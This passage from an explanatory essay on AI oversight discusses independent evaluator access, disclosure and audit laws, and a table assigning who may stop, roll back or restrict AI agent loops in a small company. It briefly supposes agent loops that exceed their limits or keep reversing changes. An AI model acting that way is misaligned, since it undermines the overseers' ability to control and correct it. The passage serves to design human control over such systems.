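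Cotra wants outside investigators to produce evidence first and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, which they rarely describe in enough detail today. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help decide what counts as safe enough. Readers could also judge whether the investigators were thorough or went easy on the company, which they can't do if only a verdict is published.

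This last point is the best available answer to Gyges, because it matters less who an evaluator's friends are if outsiders can check the evidence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The November assessment shows the difficulty. A company could meet much of Cotra's aim by publishing how it monitors its agents while keeping its training methods secret. But evidence about how fast AI is accelerating research is largely information that competitors would want. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's interpretation of this evidence in private.

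Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for the assessment, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Anthropic could not simply decline a subpoena, as it could have declined to give METR access.

### What the law adds

The law already requires some disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, and to assess and report catastrophic risk from using those models internally. Carlucci and colleagues found four control actions with no named holder, and these reports correspond to one of them. In the European Union, the code of practice under the AI Act calls on developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks.

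Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers will need an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This answers part of Gyges's third objection, since a company can't opt out of an audit that the law requires. But the company may still be able to choose a sympathetic auditor, a problem the field experiment in Gujarat found when firms chose and paid their own inspectors.

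A duty to publish, report or undergo an audit does not let an auditor halt a company's loop. Even a strict annual audit would be far too slow for that, because a loop that rewrites its instructions every night would go through about 365 versions between audits. The auditor could still check whether the company has named somebody to stop the loop, and whether that person has ever stopped it.

Carlucci and colleagues point out that current rules generally don't require companies to disclose whether their safeguards still work as intended. A published framework can stay accurate while exceptions accumulate and reviewers fall behind. Regular figures on alerts, exceptions and reviewers' workload would help an annual auditor notice this, though the company would still decide whether to stop.

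### A holder for every override

The three-loop company is too small for these laws and for a team of embedded evaluators, but it has the same gaps to fill. So far the owner alone has held nearly every important power, so the company needs a deputy for when the owner is asleep or ill. Suppose one of its engineers takes the job and has no targets for features shipped.

| Override | Who can use it | Who can reverse it |
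|---|---|---|
| Reject a change | Review loop | Build loop, by submitting a corrected version for a new review |
| Replace a faulty change | Review loop, if fixed tests prove the fault and the repair | Owner |
| Hold a release | Owner or deputy | Owner |
| Take a live change out of service | Build loop or review loop | Both loops together, or the owner |
| Lock a change that the loops keep reversing | A fixed program | Owner or deputy |
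| Stop any loop, including the update loop | Owner or deputy, or a fixed program when a loop exceeds its limits | Owner and deputy together |
| Restore old instructions | Owner or deputy | Owner, after a new audit |
| Remove a loop's permission | Owner or deputy | Owner and deputy together |

The last row corrects the imbalance that Carlucci and colleagues found. Either person can reduce what a loop may do, but both must agree to expand it or to restart a stopped loop. If one of them is away for a week, a stopped loop stays off, so the company must be able to do without it for that long.

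The company's own copy of the table should contain people's names and telephone numbers. The owner and deputy should practise stopping each loop and time how long it takes. If the update loop can put new instructions into use within five minutes but takes fifteen to stop, the people named in the table cannot stop an update in time. The owner could then delay every update by an hour, or let the deputy stop the loop from a phone.

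Nobody inside the company can override the owner. An outside reviewer could provide a modest check if the owner paid for a fixed term in advance and gave the reviewer the right to read any record and report serious problems directly to the company's main customers. The owner could still ignore the findings, but could not prevent customers from learning about them.
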